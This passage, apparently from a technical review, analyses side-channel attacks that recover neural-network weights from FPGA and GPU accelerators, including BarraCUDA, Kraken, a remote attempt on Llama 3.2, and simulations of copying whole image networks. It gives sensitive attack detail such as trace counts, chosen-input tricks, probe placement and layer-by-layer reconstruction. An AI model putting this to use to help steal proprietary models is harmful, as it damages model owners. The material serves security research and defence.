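A correlation of 0.1 therefore requires about 2,800 traces, and a correlation of 0.01 about 280,000. This approximation is for small correlations. For large ones, $\operatorname{artanh}\rho$ replaces ρ.

The 99.99% applies to each wrong candidate separately. With 255 of them, the chance that at least one ranks above the correct value is up to 2.5%. Testing 65,536 pairs of weights at the same overall risk raises the number of traces needed from 28 to about 49, so a longer list of candidates requires relatively few extra traces but a lot more computing.

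A wrong candidate whose correlation is well above zero matters far more. On the FPGA, with a single processing element, the right pair of weights had a correlation of about 0.79. By the rule, fewer than 50 traces should be enough, but Brosch and colleagues needed about 20,000. The attacker has to distinguish the right pair from the best wrong pair, which scored 0.77. Repeating the calculation for the gap between 0.77 and 0.79 gives roughly 11,000 traces, which is at least the right order of magnitude. The rule is therefore best read as a minimum.

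### When many processing elements work at once

In an accelerator with $P$ processing elements, an attacker who predicts the current of only one has to treat the others as noise. *Power Analysis Attacks*, a textbook by Mangard, Oswald and Popp, distinguishes this "switching noise" from the electronic noise of the measurement. If all the elements vary independently and by the same amount, and the electronic noise has $N$ times the variance of one element, the correlation for the right candidate is

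$$\rho = \frac{1}{\sqrt{P + N}}, \qquad n \approx 28\,(P + N)$$

Without electronic noise, ρ falls as $1/\sqrt{P}$ and the number of traces needed grows in proportion to $P$. For a 128×128 array, ρ would be about 0.008, so the attacker would need about 460,000 traces, which is a lot but feasible with the device on his own bench. When electronic noise dominates, parallelism makes less difference. With $N$ = 100, going from one element to 100 only doubles the number of traces needed, from about 2,800 to 5,600.

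The same square-root law appeared in the 2004 work on CPA, where Brier and colleagues predicted only 4 bits of a 32-bit word and treated the other 28 as noise. The theory gave a correlation of about 26%, and they measured 20%.

All of this depends on the elements being independent, and in an accelerator they often aren't.

Elements that share a weight help the attacker, as when a chip applies the same kernel weight to several positions of an image at once. The inputs differ, but the attacker knows them, so he can use a single guess at the weight to predict every element's flipped bits and add them up. The other elements then contribute signal, and the formula becomes $n \approx 28\,(1 + N/P)$, which gives about 56 traces for $N$ = 100 and $P$ = 100. This estimate assumes an ideal case, in which the attacker knows exactly which inputs the chip processes together and all the elements leak alike.

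**Elements that share an input** are the case that Brosch and colleagues studied. In their accelerator each processing element computes one neuron of a fully connected layer, so all of them receive the same input in the same cycle and multiply it by different weights. They first simulated this with no measurement noise at all, averaging over 10,000 sets of random weights and inputs. The correlation for the right candidate dropped quickly and then levelled off, and they fitted it with an exponential curve. For the eighth MAC the curve is

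$$\rho(P) = 0.482\,e^{-0.507P} + 0.393$$

The fit is only rough for small numbers of elements, giving a correlation of 0.68 for a single element where the noiseless simulation gives exactly 1. As the number of elements grows, the correlation levels off near 0.39, whereas it would fall to 0.1 with 100 independent elements.

The attack fails even though 28/0.39² gives fewer than 200 traces, because wrong candidates also keep high correlations. All the elements respond to the same changing input, so their total current follows a pattern that depends on all the weights together. Some wrong candidate may match that pattern better than any of the real weights does. With about 15 or more elements, wrong candidates correlated better on average than the real weights. For the first MAC, the limit was about ten elements. Collecting more traces doesn't help, because the attacker only gets a more precise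 measurement of the same misleading ranking.

On the FPGA the limit was lower. With about eight or more elements and 100,000 traces, none of the elements' correct weights ranked first among the candidates. In the simulation, later MACs were easier to attack than the first, but on the FPGA the limit for the eighth MAC was also about eight elements, even though the attacker already knew the seven earlier weights. Weights from a network trained on handwritten digits gave similar results to random ones. Brosch and colleagues made the attack easier in one respect by running the FPGA at only 1 MHz, slowly enough that the supply line's capacitors didn't blur neighboring clock cycles together.

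Brosch and colleagues conclude that a design of this type with more than 15 elements doesn't need masking, a defense that computes on randomized data, if attackers can only measure its total power. This seems too strong, because they tested an attacker who models one element at a time and considers only its accumulator. The total current still depends on the weights, and their experiments don't rule out a method that fits several elements together. They say an attacker could get around the limit with a small electromagnetic probe over the chip if the probe picks up only a few elements, which they put at four or fewer on their FPGA.

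The limit also doesn't carry over directly to systolic arrays, where elements working at the same moment may have different inputs. Brosch and colleagues expect the classical square-root law to hold when the inputs are independent, in which case more traces would compensate for more elements. Many designs combine shared and different inputs. In one 8×8 array they discuss, eight elements share each input while the other 56 work on different data. Brosch and colleagues leave such cases to future research. The number of processing elements alone is therefore a poor measure of an accelerator's resistance.

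### Learning the leakage in advance

CPA predicts leakage with a formula, usually a count of flipped bits, and a poor formula lowers the correlation. An attacker who can load their own weights into a second copy of the device can measure how it leaks instead of relying on a formula. This is called a profiled attack, and the best-known version is the template attack.

In the profiling phase, he loads each candidate weight in turn, runs many inputs, and records the average trace and the spread around it. These records are the templates. In the attack phase, he takes a few traces from the victim and asks which weight makes them most probable:

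$$\hat w = \arg\max_w \prod_i p(L_i \mid w, x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the input in run $i$, and the probability $p$ comes from the templates, often as a normal distribution. Each $L_i$ can include many points of the trace, so the attacker can also use leakage from the multiplier or the wires, which a formula for the accumulator leaves out. The attacker may need very few traces from the victim. Kocher and colleagues mentioned a template method that found DES keys from most smart cards with fewer than 15 traces.

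*SystemC Model of Power Side-Channel Attacks Against AI Accelerators* compares the two kinds of attack on a simulated array. The simulation breaks each multiplication and addition down into one-bit adders and counts their switching, then adds the number of bits that flip in the registers. The resulting artificial power traces let designers look for leaks before the chip is manufactured, while the design is still easy to change. With little added noise, CPA recovered all nine weights, apart from the ambiguity over doubled values. It recovered eight when the signal-to-noise ratio (the variance of the signal divided by that of the noise) was between 3.5 and 4, and none below 3.5. The template attack worked down to a ratio of 2, with 15 traces per weight.

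These thresholds hold for the number of traces in the simulation, and more traces would lower them. The comparison favors templates because the attacker profiled and attacked the same simulated device, with the same noise. Real chips of the same design differ slightly, as do measurement set-ups. Templates made for one processing element didn't fit another, so the attacker had to build a set for each. The simulated attacker could also silence most of the array by setting whole columns of inputs to zero. The paper suggests this would in theory make arrays of any size vulnerable, but it tested only nine elements.

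It is uncertain how well the simulation matches a real chip. The paper compares it with a much more detailed simulation of the individual logic gates. For one processing element, the two sets of 20,000 traces had a correlation of up to 0.65. For the whole array the match was weaker, with a rank correlation (which compares only the ordering of the values) of 0.27. When the two simulations received different inputs, the correlation was close to zero, as expected. A designer can use a simulation this accurate to detect a leak, but not to predict how many traces an attacker would need from the finished chip.

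### Testing for leakage without an attack

In 2011, researchers at Cryptography Research, where Kocher and colleagues had developed their attack, proposed a general statistical test for whether a chip leaks. Test vector leakage assessment (TVLA) looks for any difference in power between two groups of runs. Testers can use it instead of trying every known attack, since there are many and the number keeps growing.

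In the most common version, the chip processes the same fixed input in one group and random inputs in the other, with the secret unchanged. The tester then calculates, for every point in time,

$$t = \frac{m_F - m_R}{\sqrt{s_F^2/n_F + s_R^2/n_R}}$$

where $m$ is the average measurement in the fixed (F) or random (R) group, $s^2$ the variance and $n$ the number of traces. If the data had no effect on the average power, $t$ would rarely be far from zero. A value above 4.5 or below −4.5 counts as a leak. According to Whitnall and Oswald, in *A Critical Analysis of ISO 17825*, this threshold corresponds to a false alarm rate of about 0.00001 per point.

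A trace with 100,000 points would thus produce about one false alarm on average. The original procedure deals with this by repeating the test on a second set of traces and counting a leak only if it appears at the same point and in the same direction in both sets. The 2016 edition of ISO/IEC 17825, an international standard for testing cryptographic devices, kept the repetition but allowed a false alarm rate of 5% per point. Whitnall and Oswald calculate that under this standard, a device with no leak would fail more than half the time if its traces had 600 points.

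Even a genuine failure doesn't prove that an attack is possible. The value of $t$ grows with the square root of the number of traces, so any difference, however small, eventually crosses the threshold. A difference of a hundredth of a standard deviation crosses it after about 810,000 traces. The test also doesn't show what caused the difference. Moving inputs around the chip is enough to make a fixed input look different from random ones, but an attacker who wants the weights already knows the inputs. On the FPGA of Brosch and colleagues, loading the next input strongly affected the power during the first MAC. The FPGA would probably have failed a test at that point, yet CPA couldn't extract the first weight there. A tester who cares about weights can compare fixed weights with random ones, but still has to show that someone could recover the weights from the difference.

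Passing the test doesn't prove a device is secure either, partly because the test may use too few traces to detect a small leak. Whitnall and Oswald attacked three chips running the AES cipher and found that differences of roughly 0.04 standard deviations were enough to recover parts of the key. Detecting a difference that small takes about 32,500 traces, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 5% risk of missing the leak, but the standard's lower security level requires only 10,000. Detecting a difference of 0.001 standard deviations takes about 52 million traces, and researchers have attacked protected hardware with as many as 500 million.

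The test can also miss a leak because of the fixed input chosen. If a chip leaks the number of ones in an 8-bit value, and the fixed input produces the value 15, which has four ones, the chip's average power will match its average over random values, which also have four ones on average. The test then finds no difference at that point. Testers can reduce this risk by using several fixed inputs.

The basic test also compares only averages, and it checks each point in time separately. A chip can have the same average power for all data and still leak through the variance, or through the way two points in a trace vary together. Finding these leaks requires higher-order tests, which transform or combine the measurements before applying the same formula. For example, a test might first square each measurement's distance from the average. Higher-order tests matter most for masked hardware, which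 designers build so that the averages don't depend on the secret.

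## Weight extraction measured on FPGAs and GPUs

The first researchers to extract neural-network weights with these statistics targeted chips that do one multiplication at a time. In *CSI NN*, Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2019) recorded the electromagnetic emissions of microcontrollers running at 20 and 84 MHz and used CPA to recover the weights one by one. They also worked out the network's structure and distinguished activation functions by how long each took to compute. According to Brosch and colleagues, this was enough to reverse-engineer an unknown network completely, though the weights, stored as 32-bit floating-point numbers, were recovered only approximately. Published results are much more limited for chips that process many weights at once.

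### Small arrays on FPGAs

In *Power-Based Attacks on Spatial DNN Accelerators*, Li, Tiwari and Orshansky (2021) built two weight-stationary systolic arrays with 8-bit weights on an FPGA. They ran the FPGA at only 1.5 MHz because their oscilloscope couldn't sample a faster clock finely enough.

The smaller array was a single column of three processing elements. Plain CPA failed on its first weight, even with 100,000 traces. The first element has no earlier partial sum to add to, so many candidate weights give nearly the same predicted bit flips. Li and colleagues therefore kept the 50 best candidates for the first weight, found the best second and third weights to go with each, and chose the combination with the highest final correlation. This worked with 20,000 traces. The correlation was only 0.063, for which the rule of thumb $28/\rho^2$ gives a minimum of about 7,100 traces.

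The larger array had three such columns. With 460,000 traces, the same method recovered the three weights in the right-hand column and none of the other six. In this layout, one input can affect elements in neighboring columns during the same clock cycle, so their power draw rises and falls together. The attack failed on the same two columns in a simulation without any noise, which means that more traces wouldn't have helped. (Yoshida, Kubota and colleagues had reported success on an array of the same size in 2020, so the outcome apparently depends on details of the design or the attack.)

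The right-hand column was easier to attack, probably because inputs stop there instead of moving on to another column. Li and colleagues used it as a way in:

1. The attacker recovers the weights of the right-hand column with CPA.
2. He loads them into an identical FPGA, sets all its other weights to zero, and runs every input again.
3. He subtracts these recordings from the victim's traces, which removes most of the right-hand column's activity, and attacks the middle column.
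4. He adds the middle column's weights to the second FPGA, repeats the subtraction, and attacks the left-hand column.

This recovered all nine weights with 40,000 traces from the victim, plus two recordings per weight on the second FPGA. Interference between elements that share an input, which Brosch and colleagues later measured in detail, is therefore not a dependable defense against an attacker who owns a second device. But the test covered only nine elements. An array with 128 columns would take 127 rounds of subtraction, and a mistake in one column would introduce errors into the traces for every later column.

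In *Side-Channel-Assisted Reverse-Engineering of Encrypted DNN Hardware Accelerator IP and Attack Surface Exploration*, Gongye, Luo and colleagues (2024) attacked the AMD-Xilinx DPU, a commercial FPGA accelerator whose design the manufacturer distributes in encrypted form. They measured the DPU's electromagnetic emissions while it ran at 320 MHz with 8-bit weights. According to Brosch and colleagues, the attack recovered the network's structure and some weights from the first two layers, but the weight extraction worked only for filters with one input channel and one output channel. Filters in real networks usually have many channels, and the DPU processes several of them at once, so the attacker has to guess several weights together or find a probe small enough to pick out individual elements.

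### BarraCUDA: weights from general-purpose GPU cores

Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023), in *BarraCUDA*, were the first to extract weights from a GPU through a physical side channel. They presented the work at USENIX Security in August 2025. They attacked two small Nvidia computers, the Jetson Nano and the newer Jetson Orin Nano. Both ran EfficientNet-B0, a widely used image-recognition network, through TensorRT, Nvidia's software for running trained networks. The network's structure was standard apart from small changes, but its weights were random instead of trained.

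The attacker in this experiment knows the network's structure, has physical access to the victim's device, and owns a second one to practice on. He first disassembles the code that TensorRT generates to learn the order in which the GPU adds up the products. On the practice device, he then changes one weight at a time and uses the statistical test TVLA to find when that weight affects the trace. Finally, he runs CPA on the victim's traces at that point.

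| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Weight format | FP16 | INT8 |
| General-purpose cores | 128 at 920 MHz | 1,024 at 625 MHz |
| Layers attacked | First two | First |
| Parameters recovered | 9,564 | 316 |
| Most traces needed | 20 million | 3 million |
| Time to record traces | 10 days | 1 day |
| Computing time per weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |

The parameter counts come from the paper's summary of results and are hard to check. The body of the paper describes the goal as extracting a kernel from the first two layers, and the graphs show only a few individual weights. At six minutes each, extracting 9,564 parameters would take one GPU about 40 days, although the work is easy to divide among several.

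The number format determines what the attacker needs to control. With FP16, one GPU instruction does two multiplications and keeps a running total in each half of a 32-bit register, so each update to a total involves only one unknown weight. Horvath and colleagues considered only weights between −5 and 5, which leaves about 35,000 candidates for each weight. Any varied inputs work as long as the attacker knows them.

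With INT8, one instruction multiplies four inputs by four weights and adds the four products to the same total. The attacker would have to guess four weights together, testing about 4.3 billion combinations. In the first layer, Horvath and colleagues avoided this by giving the network single-channel images, so each total depended on one weight. Extracting an INT8 weight then took 300,000 traces on average, far fewer than the maximum in the table.

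They also attacked a separate network with one fully connected layer of 512 neurons and 784 inputs. For this attack they had to choose the inputs, setting three of every four to zero so that only one unknown product remained. The attack again took about 300,000 traces per weight on average. Because all 512 neurons receive the same inputs, the attacker can use the same traces for every neuron.

Choosing inputs is harder after the first layer because the attacker controls the inputs to later layers only indirectly. Horvath and colleagues suggested two approaches but tested neither. The attacker could solve equations for images that produce zeros in the right places, or record runs on many random images and keep those in which the zeros happen to occur. ReLU helps with both because it produces many zeros. If each value were independently zero half the time, one run in eight would have the three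 zeros the attacker needs, so getting 300,000 useful runs would require recording about 2.4 million.

Processing several images at once offered little protection. With 16 images per run, the GPU executed 7,232 threads instead of 512, but 500,000 traces were still enough. A small GPU can't run all those threads at once, so most of them lengthen the run without adding noise at the moment the attacker targets. A large GPU could run many more of them together.

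The measurements required physical access but no damage to the chip. Horvath and colleagues removed the heatsinks, cooled the boards with a fan, and held an electromagnetic probe near the power supply's capacitors. Recording took a long time mainly because it required so many runs. Mohammadi and colleagues reported about 15 million traces in 10 days for the Jetson Nano, or roughly 17 per second. Nvidia acknowledged the findings and recommended that users prevent physical access, but a manufacturer can't do that when the attacker buys the device.

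### Kraken: predicting a whole group of threads

BarraCUDA targeted the GPU's general-purpose cores, but large networks mostly run on Tensor Cores, the matrix units described earlier. In March 2026, Horvath and colleagues published Kraken, the first attack to extract weights from a network running on Tensor Cores. They again used the Jetson Orin Nano, now at 920 MHz, to run a network with only two convolutional layers, each with 32 kernels of 3×3 INT8 weights. The attack targeted the first layer and recovered all 288 of its weights.

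The main improvement was a better prediction of the GPU's power draw. In BarraCUDA, the attacker predicted how many bits would flip in the register of a single thread and treated every other thread as noise. But threads in a group of 32 (a warp) run together, and a Tensor Core instruction multiplies the same weight by inputs from 16 different positions in the image. The attacker knows all 16 inputs, so a single guess at the weight tells him what to expect in 16 registers. Kraken adds up the predictions:

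$$P = \sum_{i=1}^{16} \mathrm{HD}(s_i^{\text{old}}, s_i^{\text{new}})$$

Here $s_i$ is the running total for the $i$-th position and HD is the Hamming distance.

The previous section's formulas for parallel processing elements give a rough estimate of the benefit. Suppose that 16 registers vary independently with equal variance, and that the remaining noise has $N$ times the variance of one register. An attacker needs about $28(16 + N)$ traces when predicting one register and about $28(1 + N/16)$ when predicting the sum of all 16, which is 16 times fewer for any $N$.

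The measured benefit is less clear. Kraken gives the average number of traces needed for extraction as 300,000 and, in the next sentence, as 100,000. It contrasts this with the "millions of traces" that BarraCUDA needed. Some weights in BarraCUDA did need millions, but its average for INT8 weights on the same type of board was 300,000. The average therefore improved by at most a factor of three, and possibly not at all. Kraken's target also had a faster clock and used a more parallel kind of instruction, which should make the attack harder, but Kraken used a different probe, placed directly over the chip. The two experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the new prediction.

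### Using the same weight several times

One trace holds more evidence about a weight than a single instruction leaks, because the chip uses each kernel weight hundreds of times per image and many of these uses leak at different moments. A wrong guess for the weight may fit the measurements at one moment by chance, but it is unlikely to fit equally well at several. An attacker could score the guesses at each moment separately and combine the scores. Under ideal conditions, using three equally informative moments would cut the number of traces needed to a third.

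Kraken combines the moments before calculating the correlation. The attacker takes two points of the trace, $t_x$ and $t_y$, at which the chip uses the same weight, and computes

$$t_c = (t_x + t_y)^2$$

The attacker then correlates $t_c$ with the sum of the predictions for the two moments. Horvath and colleagues call this a higher-order attack, a term from attacks on masked hardware, which have to combine several points because no single one reveals the secret. Here each point already leaks, and combining them only reduces the number of measurements needed.

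For the eighth weight of the first kernel, using three moments brought the correct value to the top of the ranking after just over 10,000 traces. That is far fewer than either average, but it is one example, and the number of useful moments depends on the probe's position.

It also isn't obvious why the square of the sum works so well. Horvath and colleagues chose it because it gave the best results in their experiments. In the simple model used so far, adding two independent measurements doubles the variance of both the signal and the noise, so the correlation doesn't change. One possible explanation is that warps don't always run in the same order. If two warps sometimes swap places, each one's signal is spread over both moments, and adding the measurements from those moments recombines it. Horvath and colleagues had a similar reason for averaging each trace over three to five clock cycles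 before the attack. They left scoring each moment separately to future work.

Kraken depends on chosen inputs much as BarraCUDA's INT8 attack does. Each result written to a register depended on four unknown weights, and the attacker set three of the four inputs to zero. If he couldn't choose the inputs, he would have to guess all four weights, or 32 bits, at once, and Horvath and colleagues expect he would also need more traces. A compromise would be to set two inputs to zero and guess two weights together, which gives 65,536 combinations. They recommend guessing the first weight of each kernel together with another anyway, because its correlation is unreliable on its own, as it was in the FPGA experiments.

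The layer was also small enough that each of the GPU's four active sections processed every weight, so in principle one probe position could be enough. Horvath and colleagues found leakage in all four sections, but not every section leaked every weight. A larger network would spread its weights over more of the chip, and the attacker would have to move the probe or use several. Qaiss and colleagues point out that earlier extractions generally covered only a few weights, came from shallow layers, or assumed the attacker already knew the preceding weights.

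### Llama at one meter

Horvath and colleagues made that last assumption in the second half of Kraken, where they tried to recover a language model's weights without touching the computer. They ran Llama 3.2 1B, which has about a billion weights, on the RTX 4090 and placed the antenna 100 cm away behind glass.

They first used TVLA to test whether a change in one weight was detectable. With 300,000 traces, changing the first weight of an attention matrix produced a clear difference in the signal, including with the antenna 25 cm away and no glass. In these tests, the card processed 32 or 128 copies of the same input at once, which probably strengthens the signal because all the copies depend on the weight in the same way. A public service would instead mix inputs from different users.

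For the extraction, they targeted one weight in each of the first layer's three attention matrices. Every result written to a register depended on eight weights, and they assumed that the attacker already knew the other seven. Because all weights in this layer lie between −1 and 1 and aren't extremely close to zero, they counted only 5,106 candidates. They recorded 500 traces for each of 4,000 inputs, two million in total, and averaged the repetitions to reduce noise.

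Among 5,106 candidates, the correct value ranked first in one matrix and fifth and twelfth in the other two. These ranks are far better than chance, so weight information does reach the antenna. But the attack identified only one weight out of three, after the researchers had supplied seven other weights for each. One million traces from 25 cm without the glass gave better results than two million from 100 cm. Horvath and colleagues say that exploiting the leakage isn't yet practical.

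An attacker who didn't know the seven neighboring weights would have a much harder task, since guessing all eight together would mean guessing 128 bits. Horvath and colleagues show that he would need to guess at most 44 bits if he held the other seven inputs constant. Their combined contribution would then be a fixed 32-bit number, and he would guess that number together with the target weight, which adds about 12 bits. He can't do this with a language model, because choosing the words doesn't let him vary one input while keeping the others constant. Horvath and colleagues mention forcing values with laser faults but doubt that this is practical. They suggest attacking the individual multiplications inside the Tensor Core instead, although its internal steps are still unclear.

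### Adapters and quantized weights

An attacker has fewer weights to recover if the company adapted a public model with LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Instead of retraining a large weight matrix $W$, LoRA leaves it unchanged and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product becomes a correction:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 2,048 rows and columns, it holds about 4.2 million weights. With a rank of 8, $B$ has 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows, so together they hold 32,768 weights, or 0.8% as many. The thief can download $W$ and needs to extract only $A$ and $B$, which might be feasible even if the full model has too many weights to extract.

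Horvath and colleagues make this argument for both near-field and far-field attacks, but they didn't extract any adapter weights. They also argue that 44 bits per weight would be manageable for an attacker with enough computing power, since he would need to recover only a small set of weights. This seems optimistic, because a 44-bit search covers about 18 trillion candidates, roughly 500 million times as many as the FP16 search in BarraCUDA, which took six minutes per weight. Fewer traces would make each candidate quicker to test, but the attacker would still have to repeat the search for tens of thousands of weights. LoRA would make theft practical only if he knew or controlled the inputs well enough to keep the search much smaller.

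If the company computes the adapter's correction separately, the chip handles $A$ and $B$ directly and their weights can leak. If it instead adds the correction to $W$ in advance, which saves work during use, every weight in the matrix may differ from the public version. In principle, the attacker could still recover the correction from a small part of the matrix, because 8 suitable rows and 8 suitable columns determine a correction of rank 8. In practice, rounding the merged weights to 16 bits would distort the small differences he is looking for.

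Quantization, the conversion of trained weights to a narrow format such as INT8, also gives the attacker a little information before he measures anything. A common method scales the weights so that the one with the largest absolute value reaches the limit of the integer range. At least one weight in an INT8 matrix is then 127 or −127. Many developers quantize weights in small blocks, each with its own scale. An attacker who knows the block size, as he often would with an open model, then knows that every block contains at least one such extreme value.

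Knowing that a block contains a weight of 127 or −127 helps the attacker only a little, because he doesn't know which weight it is. If all values from −127 to 127 were equally likely, this knowledge would provide about 2 of the 256 bits in a block of 32 weights. Real weights cluster around zero, so extreme values are rarer and knowing that a block contains one provides somewhat more information. It may be more useful as a check, since a block of recovered weights without a 127 or −127 must contain at least one mistake.

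## Why copying a whole trained model is harder than copying a few weights

A single weight can be surprisingly easy to steal. In *Guess My Weight*, Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026) ran a tiny network on a microcontroller and recovered all 32 bits of the first weight in its first layer. After recording 50,000 traces with known weights on the same board, they needed only 171 traces of the unknown weight for a 99% success rate. But they could choose the input that this weight multiplied. For a weight in a deeper layer, an attacker has to calculate the input, which requires first recovering all the layers before it.

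Qaiss and colleagues studied what happens when an attacker tries to carry on to the end of the network.

### An attacker with perfect measurements

The simulated attacker is far stronger than any real one. For each input image, the simulation runs the network, takes the partial sum after every weight, and records either its Hamming weight or the number of bits that flipped. The attacker sees these counts without noise and knows the network's structure and the images. He recovers the weights one at a time with CPA, choosing among the FP16 values between about −5 and 5, and uses each recovered layer to calculate the inputs to the next.

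Qaiss and colleagues mainly attacked an eight-layer network that sorts small color photographs into ten classes with 84.45% accuracy. They also attacked two larger image networks, VGG-11 and ResNet-18, and simulated an attack on the AES cipher for comparison.

| Target | Layers | Secret values | Noise-free traces needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES (first round) | 1 | 16 key bytes | Fewer than 10 for the exact key |
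| Small network | 8 | About 550,000 weights | About 5,000 for a working copy |
| VGG-11 | 11 | About 9.7 million weights | About 20,000 for a working copy |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | About 11 million weights | More than 200,000 |

A working copy here is one as accurate as the original. An exact copy is much harder to get. Even with 150,000 traces, some of the small network's weights came out wrong. Attacking the network takes more traces than attacking AES, and little of that difference comes from the longer list of candidates, which adds relatively few traces. Qaiss and colleagues attribute the difficulty to rounding and to a loss of variety in the data.

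### Rounding makes neighboring weights look identical

In a floating-point format with three fraction bits, values are 0.125 apart between 1 and 2, and 1 apart between 8 and 16. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a weight is 1.125 or 1.25, and the input is 1. If the partial sum was 0.5, it becomes 1.625 or 1.75, which have different bits. If it was 8, the exact results are 9.125 and 9.25, but both round to 9, so no measurement of the register holding the sum can distinguish the two weights.

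Multiplication can have the same effect. With an input of 1.375, weights of 1.75 and 1.875 give 2.40625 and 2.578125, which both round to 2.5. With the same input, weights of 1 and 1.125 give 1.375 and 1.5 after rounding, so they remain distinct. Weights with large fractions give the same rounded product more often because their products are more likely to pass 2, where the spacing doubles.

FP16 has ten fraction bits, so the colliding weights are much closer together, but collisions are still common. In the small network, multiplication alone gave a weight and its neighbor the same product for about 25% of inputs. After the addition, the second weight of a kernel collided with its neighbor for about half of inputs. For weights late in a long sum, the rate approached 100%, because the partial sum tends to grow as the chip adds more products.

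Extra traces help because they are more likely to include an input that separates two candidates. One such input is enough if the measurements are perfect, but the attacker needs many if they are noisy. Different sums can also produce the same count of bits, which happens less often with the Hamming distance than with the Hamming weight. The attacker needed 20,000 traces to make a working copy of the small network using the Hamming weight, compared with 5,000 using the Hamming distance.

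Floating-point numbers also make some very different weights hard to tell apart. Doubling a number changes only its exponent. For the first weight of a kernel, the correct value and the strongest wrong candidate with a different exponent gave counts that differed by at most one bit in at least 98% of cases. The sign can also be ambiguous if a layer's inputs are never negative, as after ReLU. Flipping the sign of a kernel's first weight then flips the sign bit of every nonzero product, which shifts their counts by a constant that correlation ignores. If the attacker picks the wrong sign for the first weight, the later weights also come out with the wrong sign.

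The attacker can repair these sign errors. In the last layer, a reversed kernel makes the copy consistently wrong about one class, which he can detect with a few labeled images. In earlier layers, a reversed kernel lowers the correlations he finds in the next layer.

### Less variety in deeper layers

An image classifier has to give thousands of different dog photographs the same label, so its layers progressively discard the differences between them. In deep layers, many images therefore produce the same values, often zeros. If a weight's input takes only a few values, wrong guesses for that weight can match the traces perfectly. If the input is always zero, the weight can't be recovered at all, but it also doesn't affect the network's output for those images.

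Input data varies more at some of the positions a kernel visits than at others, so the attacker can find more variety by using a different part of the image. When Qaiss and colleagues used one fixed position throughout, the attack on VGG-11 failed even with 40,000 traces. The attack produced a working copy when they instead chose the position with the most distinct input values for each weight.

The evidence is thin for the conclusion that the number of traces needed grows exponentially with depth. In VGG-11, the second layer needed 500 traces, the third 1,000, the fourth 2,000 and the fifth 5,000. If the number had kept doubling, the eleventh layer would have needed more than 250,000, yet 20,000 were enough for a working copy of the whole network. Depth does seem to matter more than size, since the attack failed in the second-to-last layer of ResNet-18, which is deeper than VGG-11 but has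 a similar number of weights.

### Why untrained networks mislead

BarraCUDA targeted a network with random weights and fed it random inputs. This is normal practice in cryptography, where keys are random anyway, but trained weights are not random, so recovering them is a different problem.

Qaiss and colleagues gave their small network random weights between −5 and 5, and from the fourth layer on, the results grew too large for FP16. With the default starting weights of PyTorch, a common software library for neural networks, the results shrank toward zero instead. In both cases the results lost their variety, and the attack got every weight wrong from the fourth or fifth layer onward. With the same 10,000 traces, the attack reached much deeper layers of the trained network. A test on an untrained network can therefore make deep layers look safer than they are.

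On the trained network, random inputs also led to more errors than real photographs in nearly every layer, and the gap widened with depth. An attacker would therefore do better with the kind of data the model was built for, which is usually easy to obtain.

### Adding realistic noise

Even modest noise greatly increases the number of traces needed to copy the whole network. When the noise had a standard deviation of 4 bit flips, a working copy of the small network took about 200,000 traces instead of 5,000. At a standard deviation of 8 it took about 400,000, and at 16, 800,000 were too few. Qaiss and colleagues describe this growth as exponential too, although doubling the noise from 4 to 8 only doubled the number of traces.

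A realistic noise level was estimated by simulating BarraCUDA's setting and raising the noise until the results resembled the published ones, which gave a standard deviation of 850. If the bits of a 16-bit register flip at random, the number of flips has a standard deviation of only 2, so the noise is 425 times larger than the signal. The rule of thumb $n \approx 28/\rho^2$ then gives about five million traces to reject a candidate unrelated to the right one, and many more are needed to reject a candidate close to it.

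At this noise level, with 12.24 million traces, the simulated attack recovered 86% of the first layer's weights exactly and 76% of the second's. That test used an untrained EfficientNet-B0 and gave the attacker the correct earlier weights at every step. With a trained EfficientNet-B0, real images and no such help, the attack recovered 33.9% of the first layer's weights and 1.74% of the second's. These conditions changed together, so it isn't clear how much of the drop comes from the trained weights and how much from the attacker's own mistakes.

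These percentages count a weight as wrong even if only its last bit is off, so 33.9% may understate how close the first layer was to usable. The collapse in the second layer makes that doubtful. But the noise estimate comes from one experiment with one probe position, and the simulated attacker used only one position in the image for each weight. An attacker who predicts 16 registers together, as in Kraken, and combines several uses of a weight might recover more of the model from the same recordings.

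### A working copy needn't be exact

A copied network usually still works when its weights are slightly wrong, unlike a cipher key, which is useless with even one wrong bit. The copy of the small network matched the original's accuracy after 5,000 traces, long before its weights were exact.

The rounding that makes weights hard to recover also removes the effects of many small mistakes in them. Qaiss and colleagues changed one weight by the smallest possible step and tracked the partial sums after it. Within a few additions, more than 80% of the sums were identical to the originals. ReLU removes other errors by turning all negative totals into zero. Convolutions and max pooling (which keeps only the largest value in each small region) tend to spread errors, since each output depends on several inputs. A large error in one weight, such as a reversed sign, can therefore ruin everything computed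 after it, but a small error is much less likely to do so.

An approximate copy is also enough to plan further attacks. Qaiss and colleagues used their copies to alter images slightly so that the original network would misclassify them. After 5,000 traces, these images worked almost as well as images made with an exact copy, and better than those made with a substitute trained from scratch.

An attacker who can't copy the whole model can keep the layers he has recovered and train the rest. He can tell where extraction fails, since the best candidate there no longer stands out from the others. The more layers Qaiss and colleagues recovered, the fewer labeled images they needed to bring the copy within 1.1 percentage points of the original's accuracy. The saving in labeled images may be smaller in practice, because an attacker could also start from a public image network instead of training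 from scratch.

### Whole numbers and language models

All of this concerns image networks that calculate in FP16. Qaiss and colleagues leave integer models to future work and suggest that these may be easier to attack. That seems likely for the rounding problem, because an accumulator with enough bits adds INT8 products exactly. Neighboring weights therefore always give different sums unless the input is zero, and there are only 256 candidates. But the data would still become less varied, and candidates would still resemble each other when one is double the other. An error of one step is also larger in INT8 than in FP16, though rounding each layer's results back to 8 bits may absorb some errors. Horvath and colleagues recovered a complete INT8 layer with Kraken, but it was a first layer whose inputs they chose, so their result doesn't show how deep such an attack could go.

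Large language models differ in ways that help and hurt the attacker. The Llama model in Kraken added its bfloat16 products in 32-bit floating point, which can hold each ordinary product exactly. Two neighboring weights give the same sum only once the running total is roughly 65,000 times larger than the product. In FP16, this starts when the running total is about as large as the product. Rounding should therefore be a much smaller obstacle. The model also reuses the same weights for each word of a prompt, which provides more data per run. Its deep layers may keep more variety than those of a ten-class image network because it chooses among many thousands of possible next words, though nobody seems to have tested this with CPA.

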